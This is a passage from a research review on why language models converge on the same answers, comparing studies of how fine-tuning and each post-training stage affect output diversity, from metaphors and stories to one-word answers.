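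A calculation shows why the starting probability matters so much. Under full fine-tuning, one river example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Suppose every copy of any answer multiplies that answer's odds by 7.

| Share before | One copy | Five copies | Seven copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 7% | 99% | over 99% |
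| 0.001% | 0.007% | 14% | 89% |

If the sandwich started at one answer in 100,000, it would still be far too rare to appear in 100 samples after a single copy, and it would become common between the fifth and seventh copies. This is close to what happened. The invented rule is only a rough guide, since the extra photograph example did not raise the photograph's share at all. But it shows that the results can be explained without treating amplifying an answer and introducing one as separate processes. The same effect could produce both outcomes, with the number of copies needed growing with the logarithm of the odds against the answer. Reading the model's probability for "sandwich" before and after training would test this directly, because 100 samples can't distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a thousand.

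The experiments covered one task, five topics and one base model. The dataset was tiny compared with the millions of examples in a commercial pipeline, and Fortier and colleagues did not test broad changes to its content. They acknowledge all these limits.

### Training a model towards one side

The one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues involved much more training, and afterwards models chose the trained end of a cultural value on nearly every held-out question. The main questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty. The questions cover six values, and the team trained one copy of each model towards each end of each value, making twelve runs per model. In each run, they used 219–254 questions, presented each in both answer orders, and repeated the full set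 three times.

The shift also appeared when the models answered in their own words instead of picking from options. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully on the trained side, and Llama-3.1's average rose from 4.0 to 6.1.

Before training, the model took the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of held-out political questions from US surveys. The team trained one copy towards that group and another towards very conservative Republicans, and on average the copies took the trained side on 93% of questions. The conservative copy must therefore have risen from 18% to at least 86%, since the liberal copy could not have scored above 100%.

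Fine-tuning therefore reversed the model's dominant answer. However, the three starting models were not necessarily base models in the sense used here. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, was already a finished assistant. The experiments show how post-training can change an existing preference, but they do not show whether that preference came from pretraining.

The starting preference mattered more when the team used RLHF with a strong KL penalty. At β = 0.1 (converted, because the paper defines β inversely), the model stayed on the side it had originally favoured for four of the six values, whichever side the reward model preferred. The trained side's average share was 57%, and it reached 90% only at β = 0.02. These percentages compare the probabilities of two answer letters, which together had only 13% of the model's probability at β = 0.1, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

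The results also roughly fit the earlier formula for the tipping point, in which the critical β is proportional to the reward gap if the starting odds are the same. The reward model that favoured deference to authority separated the two options by a median of 0.42, and the trained model switched its preference at β = 0.02. The reward model that favoured competitive achievement separated them by 0.08, about a fifth as much, and the trained model switched at β = 0.005.

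The reward gaps shrank when the preference data contained disagreement. At the weakest penalty, a 75–25 split still produced the trained answer on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels, but a 55–45 split produced it on 70%.

### Losing the other side, and getting it back

A model may favour one answer by default and still give another on request. Dierking and colleagues call this ability steerability. To test it, they described one side of a value to the model and told it to answer accordingly, then did the same with the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. For Llama-3.1, SFT reduced the share of steerable questions from 88% to 0.9%. After SFT, the model chose the trained option on almost every question, even when told to choose the other.

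The team asked whether the model could no longer tell which option matched the instruction, or could tell but chose the trained one anyway. They gave it a description of one side and asked which option expressed it. The share of questions on which the model got both sides right fell from 76% to 11%, and most steering failures occurred on questions where it also failed this test.

Fine-tuning the fully trained models only on recognition questions, covering both sides, reversed most of the damage. Recognition returned to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. In one run, the default weakened to 35%.

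Even before the repair, the model had not completely lost the other view. When told to oppose its training, it still leaned the requested way in answers written in its own words, averaging 5.1 out of 7, down from 6.3. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a convergence without removing the alternatives from the model. So finding other answers in an assistant, or recovering them with a little training, doesn't show that the dominant answer came from pretraining.

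Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the default from narrowing in the first place. A developer chooses a target share for each perspective, and training adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from those shares. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective s the share p(s) and the target is q(s), the new optimum is

p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−a) · q(s)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

Suppose RLHF would produce a 98–2 split between two perspectives and the target is 50–50. Setting λ equal to β gives a split of about 88–12, and setting λ to nine times β gives about 60–40. The mix of answers within each perspective stays the same as under RLHF.

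In two preliminary tests, the method moved the distribution closer to its target while another value was being rewarded. But the practical version matches the target across all relevant questions combined, so a model could meet it by always giving one answer to half the questions and the opposite answer to the other half. Its answers would be balanced overall but would not vary when the same prompt was repeated.

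### Elias and the lighthouse

The evidence so far comes from artificial datasets. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched a real dataset for the source of a convergence. They used five simple prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four assistants (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model). Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one word from a list of 11. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and the name Elias in 26.5%.

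The table compares how often some of these words occur per million words of text. The last two columns come from Olmo 3's training data.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

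The name Elias is about 13 times as common in the post-training stories as in pretraining fiction, and Elara is 90 times as common. This makes post-training a plausible source of the names. The case is weaker for the setting, because the lighthouse is only about twice as common and "keeper" is less common.

Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. These stories make up 3.0% of those in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Some later papers treat this as a full account of where the words come from. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, call it an end-to-end attribution. Hamilton and Mimno claim less, saying that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain their dominance.

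These counts do not establish a cause. The 11 words include "baker", "mayor" and "conductor", so many of the 3,053 stories may not involve Elias or a lighthouse. For the preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story. DPO responds to the difference between the accepted and the rejected story, so if Elias appears equally often in both, these pairs would do little to make his name more likely. All four models they sampled were finished assistants, so the Olmo base model might also write about lighthouses after a suitable prompt. Establishing the cause would require retraining the model without these stories.

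Lighthouse stories make up 3.9% of the training stories but 88.3% of the output. Part of this gap may come from the prompts. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, while the test prompts asked only for a story. Lighthouse stories cluster in generic fiction, so their share among answers to equally vague requests is probably higher than 3.9%. However, they do not dominate any of the topics that Hamilton and Mimno identified.

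Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment also teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave the harmless lighthouse stories. To raise the share of stories with one of the 11 words from 3.9% to 88.3%, training would have to multiply the odds of such a story by about 188. Under the formula for reward training, a reward advantage of 0.52 would be enough at β = 0.1. But a harmless story could be about almost anything, so avoiding unsafe material explains why fan fiction disappears but not why Elias replaces it.

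Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same kind of concentration on names in stories from 20 models. When they gave the models a list of familiar names to avoid, the models began repeating others. The tendency to repeat names can therefore persist even when the names change. If training on a few thousand stories made Elias a favourite, removing those stories might only produce a different one.

### Fine-tuning on varied answers

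Fine-tuning data can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, C = Σ pᵢ², and divides the model's C by the C of the people it was meant to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than the people's, and below 1 means they are more varied.

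They show that SFT on limited data can miss in either direction. For a given prompt, let p be the target distribution and b the model's average error over many training runs with fresh samples of data. The expected ratio is

1 + (variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / C(p)

The first two terms in the brackets are never negative and make the model too narrow. The last term can have either sign. It is negative, for example, if the model still gives the common answers too little probability.

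The variance term narrows a model's output even when the model has no bias. The earlier mix of 50% rivers, 30% thieves and 20% weavers has a C of 0.38. A model that exactly copied the proportions in ten random examples would be right on average, but most sets of ten would over-represent at least one subject. Its expected C is 0.38 + 0.62/10, or 0.442, which is 16% too high. With 100 examples, the excess is under 2%.

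Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's C differs from the target's by at most √KL(p‖q), where q is the model's distribution. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. So a model that fits varied data well enough must be nearly as varied as the data.

To test this on human answers, they fine-tuned four models on three large opinion surveys. The models were already instruction-tuned, and three of them started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the code, two models initially wrote more varied code than humans and two wrote less varied code. All four moved closer to the human level.

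Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes narrowed a model's responses. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level on all three surveys but became much narrower early in training, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, before recovering.

This suggests another reading of the first metaphor experiment, which used only 30 training metaphors. Fitting so few examples may have produced some of the concentration that Fortier and colleagues describe as revealed. It would not easily explain which answers the models favoured, though. If chance had selected them, LoRA and full fine-tuning should have produced different favourites, but they agreed on four of the five topics. The favourites probably came from pretraining, while the small dataset may have added to their lead.

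### Dose, breadth and plausibility

The studies appear to conflict on whether fine-tuning can introduce a convergence, but they differ greatly in how strong the fine-tuning was and in what the model was likely to answer before it.

| Training data | The answer before training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One metaphor among 985 examples | Already the favourite | 48–92% of answers |
| One metaphor among 985 examples | Sixth most frequent | 1–12% |
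| One metaphor among 985 examples | A food, never given | 0% |
| Five to seven copies of one metaphor | A food, never given | The model learns it |
| Hundreds of questions, all answered from one side | One of two options in the prompt | Nearly 100% |
| Thousands of varied survey answers | Several options in the prompt | Variety close to the human level |

The dose of fine-tuning explains the contrast between one sandwich and seven. It also distinguishes the metaphor experiments from those of Dierking and colleagues, in which every training example favoured the same side. Dose also mattered within their RLHF set-up, where the original preference survived under a strong KL penalty but usually not under a weak one.

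Breadth matters because examples can reinforce one another. A model trained on hundreds of questions about unrelated decisions, all answered in favour of personal freedom, learns a general rule that it can apply to a new question. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich gives a model little it can apply elsewhere. The five food metaphors shared a theme, but 30 metaphors that did not use the test vehicles outnumbered them. Fortier and colleagues did not test training data in which all 35 metaphors compared something to food, which would show whether a broad pattern can overcome an implausible answer.

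The main reason not to generalise from values to metaphors is that the answers differed in how plausible they were to the model. In the value and survey experiments, the prompt listed the possible answers, so even an option the model tended not to choose was readily available. In the metaphor experiments, the model had to produce the sandwich metaphor unaided. It is much easier to reverse a preference between two available answers than to make an answer common when the model almost never gives it.

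Ordinary post-training probably resembles the easier task more often. In Parikh's test of Olmo, "serendipity" became the most common choice only after SFT, and the smaller Olmo 3 seems to have moved from thieves to rivers. "Serendipity" and rivers are both conventional answers that would have appeared many times in the pretraining data, so a modest, unintended regularity in the post-training data could be enough to make them the most common.

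## At which stage of post-training does diversity fall?

Fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers or widen them, depending on the data. Post-training usually has several stages, and researchers have tried to find out which of them narrows the answers by sampling from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save after each stage. Between them, they have implicated every stage, and some of their results for the same model conflict.

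### Earlier answers

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF produced less varied outputs than SFT, according to the summary by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues add that diversity fell both among repeated answers to one input and across answers to different inputs. The first kind of loss is what this report calls homogeneity, while the second means that a model handles unrelated requests in a similar way.

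*Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) examined each step of the pipeline separately. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it attributed the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step. Later work gave conflicting answers. In 2025, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, while Dang and colleagues found a loss at SFT in reasoning tasks. In those tasks, SFT made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

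Karouzos and colleagues object that these studies attribute the fall in diversity to a training method without separating the method's effect from that of the data used with it. A developer who runs DPO also chooses a set of preference pairs, and either could cause a fall in diversity after that stage. They therefore looked for a case where the same methods had been used with different data.

### Three versions of Olmo 3

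The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, Think and Instruct at three stages each, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions about values. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and they removed any reasoning before comparing the answers.

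Their main measure is mean pairwise cosine distance, which is one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

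Average similarity rises from 0.68 in the base model to 0.88 in Think and 0.89 in Instruct. The Vendi Score falls from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8.

Results on single tasks can differ greatly from the average. Reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base diversity from Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though its average across tasks was 5%. In Think, DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and code tasks. Think's largest losses were on PRISM, a collection of value-laden conversations (−78%), and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (−79%).

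Wording didn't become more uniform along with meaning. For stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models use varied language to express much the same content. However, a classifier that detects contradictions between texts still labeled the stories as logically distinct, so the embeddings could also reflect a shared style or plot structure.

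Two features of the set-up affect the measured fall in opposite directions. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6, but the Olmo team recommends 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature probably narrowed the base model's output more than that of the tuned models, which was already peaked, and so made the fall look smaller. The base model's answers were also often poor. It scored −2.0 on WildBench, a test of general helpfulness, while Instruct scored 6.1. Irrelevant answers inflate measured diversity, as explained earlier, which exaggerates the fall.

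### Is it the method or the data?

Karouzos and colleagues point to the data because the same sequence of methods reduced diversity by different amounts. The SFT answers for Think came from two related reasoning models, and diversity fell on all 15 tasks, including those unlike the training prompts. The researchers suggest that the narrow source of the answers mattered more than any overlap between the training and test questions. The Instruct data came from a wider range of models, including several versions of GPT, and Instruct lost less diversity.

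However, Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base diversity. Instruct's own round of SFT reduced that loss to 38%, and DPO then removed almost all of the diversity that this round had restored. The full sequence of changes for Instruct is therefore −62, +24, −23 and −5 percentage points.

The case against blaming SFT as a method is therefore stronger than it appears from the table. One round of training with the cross-entropy loss lowered diversity and another raised it, as we would expect if SFT moves a model towards the level of variety in its training examples.

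This evidence doesn't show which property of the examples mattered. The Instruct data also dropped the reasoning, added examples of calling software functions and covered different requests. Training a narrowed model on almost any new data might have made its output more diverse, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so we don't know whether the loss would have been 38%, smaller or larger. In their abstract, they say that data composition determines the collapse, but elsewhere they say more carefully that the two vary together.

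The DPO results have a similar problem. DPO removed 11% of the diversity that Think had left after SFT and 37% of what Instruct had left. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO did little to Think because SFT had left little to remove, but that alone would not explain why DPO removed a smaller proportion. They suggest that in a model that has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer, so it learns little from the difference between them. This is plausible but untested, and the preference data also differed. The Instruct pairs included longer conversations and comparisons judged by GPT models.

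### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this may be because training changed their answers little overall. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models solved between 49% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think. Judges preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if the two were equally good. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes little of the loss in diversity.

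RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. This fits the earlier account of reward training, because a reward that accepts fewer answers removes more of them. None of the RL-Zero models were rewarded for open-ended writing, so these results are weak evidence of how a human preference reward would affect metaphors or stories.

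### Does the reasoning format narrow the answers?

Reasoning before answering might itself lead Think to one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the model an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. At every stage of training, its outputs were about as diverse without reasoning as with it, though stories became slightly more varied. Removing the reasoning clearly affected the model, because accuracy fell by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers.

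Parikh found a different effect in the one-word census. He turned reasoning off in 25 models that allow it, and 22 of them gave less conventional answers. Their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, where each extra bit means the other models give an answer half as often. The results are compatible because a model can give unusual answers and still repeat them, as Claude Fable 5 did with gouda. Together they suggest that reasoning can affect which answer a model tends to give even where it has little effect on how much its answers vary.

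### Starting the comparison after SFT

Fortier and colleagues compared stages using 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, the dataset used in the Artificial Hivemind study. They sampled 50 replies to each prompt from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two sizes of Tülu 3, another Allen Institute family, which builds on the Llama 3.1 base models. After SFT, the replies to most prompts already had a mean pairwise similarity above 0.7. DPO and RLVR raised the average further, though Fortier and colleagues call the increase modest.

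They infer that outputs converge before preference tuning begins, and may do so before alignment altogether. The comparison only partly supports the first claim. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, replies with different ideas also scored about 0.7, so a score slightly above that does not necessarily reflect a shared idea.

The comparison by Fortier and colleagues can't show whether outputs were already similar before SFT, because it includes no base models. They left these out because the special prompts that base models need would distort the comparison. Without them, high similarity after SFT is equally compatible with a base model whose outputs were already that similar and with one whose outputs SFT made far more similar. Their case for pretraining therefore rests on the fine-tuning and prompting experiments described earlier.

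Fortier and colleagues also ranked the 100 prompts by how similar the replies were and compared the rankings between stages. The rank correlations ranged from 0.870 to 0.994, so the prompts with the most uniform replies after SFT were nearly the same ones after DPO and RLVR. They conclude that the later stages raise similarity across prompts without changing which prompts produce it. That may be right, but some of the stability probably comes from the prompts. A prompt that calls for a short reply in a fixed format will tend to keep its rank even if the model's ideas change.

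### One word at a time

Parikh avoided most of the difficulties with style and length by asking each checkpoint for one-word answers. He sampled 20 answers to each of his 96 prompts. The table shows the effective number of answers per category, calculated from their average entropy, and in brackets how often the model gave the answer most common across the 105 models in the census.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
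| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 9.1 (23%) | 2.5 (54%) | 2.2 (58%) | 2.1 (57%) |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 8.2 (25%) | 3.7 (37%) | 2.8 (43%) | 2.7 (42%) |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 15.1 (5%) | 7.6 (22%) | 7.4 (19%) | 8.0 (18%) |

Diversity falls most during SFT in all three models. SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in entropy in the larger Olmo model and 73% in the smaller one. Tülu became slightly more varied after its last stage of training. In all three models, the favourite answers became more common as the range of answers shrank, so SFT moved these models towards the answers that other companies' assistants give.

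Part of the step comes from the models learning to answer the prompt. The base models received each prompt as raw text to continue, and the word a program extracts from a rambling continuation may not name a cheese or a tree. Parikh avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly, and SFT had a much smaller effect by that measure. In the larger Olmo model, the favourite's share of the shortlist's probability rose by about a third, while its share of all sampled answers more than doubled. Some of that difference must come from probability that the base model had placed outside the shortlist, either on unusual answers or on text that didn't answer the prompt.

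Later stages can undo what SFT introduces. The larger Olmo model first gave the word "serendipity" after SFT, and the word's share fell from 14% to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Parikh found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples in the SFT data. In some of them, a model calls a tool that returns a random word, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. He treats this as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. The two smaller models never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage, although one of them, Olmo 3 7B, comes from the same developer.

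### The case for DPO

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about where diversity is lost. Liu was interested in diversity as a warning sign. If a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement can alert users that it may be wrong. Users lose this warning if the model gives the same answer every time. To measure how often that happens, Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question, grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

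The main comparison between stages used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter assistant built from the Mistral base model with SFT and then DPO. A second run of the comparison used Tülu 3, whose last checkpoint was also trained with reinforcement learning. Both runs used the first 200 questions.

| Stage | Zephyr: questions with one group | Zephyr: average groups | Tülu 3: questions with one group | Tülu 3: average groups |
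| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Final | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes from the rise to 4.0% that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. But with 200 questions, the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of only five questions, from three to eight. Even if the three were all among the eight, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06. The average number of groups, which is calculated from all 200 questions, fell by nearly the same amount at SFT (0.65) as at DPO (0.62).

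A third measure does favour his conclusion. The average entropy of Zephyr's next-token distribution fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounts for 70% of the drop. But token entropy, like the branching factor, doesn't show whether the model's outputs contain fewer ideas.

In the Tülu results, by contrast, SFT reduced the average number of groups, and the later stages reversed most of that drop. These numbers fit Liu's description of the effect of DPO as dependent on the recipe, but not his claim that both sets of checkpoints show DPO driving the collapse.

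Grouping answers by shared characters can also miss ideas repeated in different words. Liu compared this method with grouping by embedding on 790 questions answered by Qwen3-14B, a larger assistant from Alibaba. For 322 of them, the answers formed several groups by wording but only one by embedding. The comparisons between stages used wording alone, so they could have missed much of the loss of diversity at either stage. The grouping also depends on answer length. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen's answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the share of questions whose answers formed a single group fell from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts can differ in more places.

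The strongest effect in the paper is in Qwen3-14B, whose base version gave a single group of answers on 1.0% of questions and whose tuned version did so on 28.5%. Nobody can locate the stage at which this increase occurred, because Alibaba has not released the checkpoints in between.

### Nucleation and settling

SFT might narrow a model in a different sense, by making it respond the same way however one phrases the request. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied this in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, using 15 random-choice tasks such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They began the model's reply with each of 100 different openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally". For each opening they collected 2,000 valid answers, giving 100 distributions for every task and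 training stage.

Samanta and colleagues compare the results to a liquid freezing. The base model is the liquid, in which different openings produced very different distributions. One might favour 7 and another 1. After SFT, all 100 openings produced nearly the same distribution, which resembled one that the base model had already produced. They call this distribution the seed, and the collapse onto it nucleation, the point at which a crystal starts to form. During the later settling phase, DPO and reinforcement learning shifted probability among the seed's main answers but added few new ones.

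As the seed, they chose the base distribution closest to the ones the model produced after SFT, measured by the average squared difference between the probabilities. To measure settling, they took the seed's most likely answers, up to a total probability of 90%, and tracked how much probability the model gave that set at later stages. By the end of training, this had risen to about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

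The measure of settling can stay high even when the dominant answer changes. Suppose the seed gives 50% to the digit 7, 25% to 3 and 15% to 4. A later model that always answered 4 would have all its probability in that set and appear perfectly settled. The results therefore support a limit on which answers become common, but not the stronger claim that the base model's most likely answer remains the most likely.

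The agreement between openings after SFT is the most secure finding, because it does not depend on the choice of seed. It matches the small effect of paraphrasing that Jiang and colleagues observed in finished assistants. The claim that SFT selects a distribution already present in the base model is weaker. With 100 varied distributions to choose from, one will probably be fairly close to whatever SFT produces, and Samanta and colleagues picked it after seeing the result. They report that a seed from OLMo 2 also predicts the behaviour of Tülu 3, but they chose this seed because it was close to Tülu's answers after SFT. Testing that prediction would require choosing the seed before looking at the tuned model, which they list as future work.

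*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) suggests that such a prediction would be difficult. It compares number choices in 15 pairs of base and tuned models and reports that tuning concentrates each model's choices on its own favourite numbers, which cannot be predicted from the base version. Base models already chose the lowest and highest numbers in a range less often than the rest, and tuned models almost never chose them. Only the tuned models avoided round numbers.

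These findings conflict with a strong version of nucleation, in which the base model fixes the outcome. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which the base model can produce many different distributions and SFT determines which of them remains, so SFT still strongly influences which answer is dominant.

Samanta and colleagues also tested colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the tasks closest to the river example. With their 100 openings, they found no matching base distribution for either task, so they used the average distribution after SFT instead. Later stages concentrated on the main answers in that distribution. This is evidence of settling, but it does not test nucleation for metaphors.

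### Why the studies disagree

Four of the studies examined the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so differences between models can't explain their disagreements about it.

| Study | What it compared | Change at SFT | Change after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu | Wording of ten short factual answers | Less varied | More varied again |
| Parikh | One-word answers | Much less varied | Almost no change |
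| Fortier and colleagues | Embeddings of long open-ended replies | Not measured | More alike |
| Samanta and colleagues | Random choices under 100 openings | Much less varied | More concentrated |

All three studies that include the base model find a loss of diversity at SFT. They differ on what happens next, probably in large part because they measured different types of answers. Preference tuning teaches a model a consistent style, and Fortier and colleagues noticed more formatting, such as bold text, in replies from the final checkpoints. A shared style can raise the embedding similarity of long replies, but a one-word answer is too short to show it, which may be why Parikh saw almost no further change.

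The comparison between the base model and the SFT model has its own distortion, because SFT is the only step that changes how researchers must prompt the model, from raw text to a chat format. Yun and colleagues (2025) found that chat templates reduce diversity by themselves, as Fortier and colleagues report. A study that switches from a plain prompt to a chat prompt when it moves from the base model to the SFT model will attribute the effects of both the template and the training to SFT.

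Training recipes also differ in how they affect diversity. On the same questions and measure, Zephyr lost variety at DPO and Tülu 3 did not. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2, which descends from the same base model through further training, did so in only 7. Training after the base model can therefore increase the variety of a model's answers as well as reduce it. When Parikh asked for each model's single most likely answer, V3.2 moved much closer to the other models, which suggests that its training mostly spread out the sampled answers and changed the most likely ones less.

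The order of the stages also matters, because a stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages left. In Olmo 3 Think, SFT removes 62% and DPO removes 4%, but DPO might remove far more if it came first. Such percentages apply to a particular training sequence, not to SFT or DPO in general.

On present evidence, SFT usually causes the largest measured loss, although prompting and learning to answer inflate it by an unknown amount. The effect of preference tuning ranges from a substantial further loss in Olmo 3 Instruct to none in Tülu's one-word answers. These results weaken the older view that RLHF or DPO is the main cause. They do not favour the pretraining account, because SFT is part of post-training, and a loss at that stage could reflect either narrow SFT examples or a convergence already latent in the pretrained model that those examples bring out.

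### How much of the loss is only bad answers?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. If post-training removes the wrong ones, diversity falls and users lose nothing. Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Lake and colleagues (2025) the view that the collapse in diversity is just this kind of quality control. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models produce more diverse high-quality outputs than other models do.

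A tuned model can be more repetitive overall and still offer more good ideas. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, but only five are readable, each with a different plot. A tuned model writes 16 readable stories that share six plots. Any two of the tuned model's stories are more likely to resemble each other, but a reader gets six usable plots from them, one more than the base model offers.

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of loss on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. If, for example, the distance between answers fell by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, half the loss would be genuine narrowing and the other half would come from removing errors.

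| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
| --- | --- |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

IFEval is the closest of these to an open-ended request, because an answer counts as correct if it follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and its content can otherwise be almost anything. Most of the diversity loss on IFEval is genuine, but most of the loss in programming, where any fault makes an answer wrong, is not.

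The programming figures may be too low because they come from an embedding model for ordinary text, which can miss differences in how two programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, using a distance from 0 to 1. Think scored 0.53 on HumanEval, while the base and RL-Zero models scored 0.89 on MBPP. Because the benchmarks differ, the comparison suggests a real narrowing in structure but doesn't reliably measure it.

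The calculation also requires at least two correct answers per question. A weak base model produces two mainly on easier questions, where most solutions follow the same method. This would lower its diversity among correct answers and make the genuine loss look smaller.

Removing errors can make majority voting less useful. This common way to improve accuracy involves sampling many solutions and taking the most frequent final answer, and it works best when the wrong solutions reach different answers. Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each solved about 49% of one set of algebra problems, but voting improved the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15% and Think's by 7%. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question was written to elicit.

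Metaphors and stories have no set of wrong answers to remove. Judges preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Some of the base model's distinct stories must have been bad, but nobody has counted how many. Better quality cannot explain why the river metaphor for time dominates, because comparing time to a thief or a weaver is not an error. A filter that removed only bad metaphors would have left those comparisons in their original proportions.

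### Larger models

The available comparisons suggest that even if base models become more varied as they grow, their tuned versions do not. In Parikh's stage results, the effective number of answers was slightly higher for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model (9.1) than for the 7-billion-parameter one (8.2). After post-training, it was lower for the larger model (2.1) than for the smaller (2.7).

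The pattern was partly similar when West and Potts had models play hide and seek and rock paper scissors. The larger base model came closer to random play than the smaller one in both games. The larger tuned versions did better than the smaller ones at hide and seek, but in rock paper scissors the worst of them lost by a wider margin than at the smaller size.

The two Olmo models belong to different releases, and Parikh ran the larger one at reduced numerical precision, so the small difference between the base models could have causes other than size. The difference after SFT is larger, 2.5 answers against 3.7. Other studies have found that larger assistants in a family tend to produce less varied output than smaller ones. Parikh cites NoveltyBench, and Karouzos and colleagues cite a linguistic diversity benchmark by Guo and colleagues (2025).

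Training with cross-entropy loss could make the gap in diversity between base models and assistants grow with model size, because a larger model can match its training data more closely at every stage. In pretraining, this would make the base model more varied, since it can reproduce more of the variety in human text, including rare answers that a small model never learns. In SFT, it would make the assistant less varied, since the model can fit a much narrower set of examples more exactly.

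## Why do models from different developers give the same answers?

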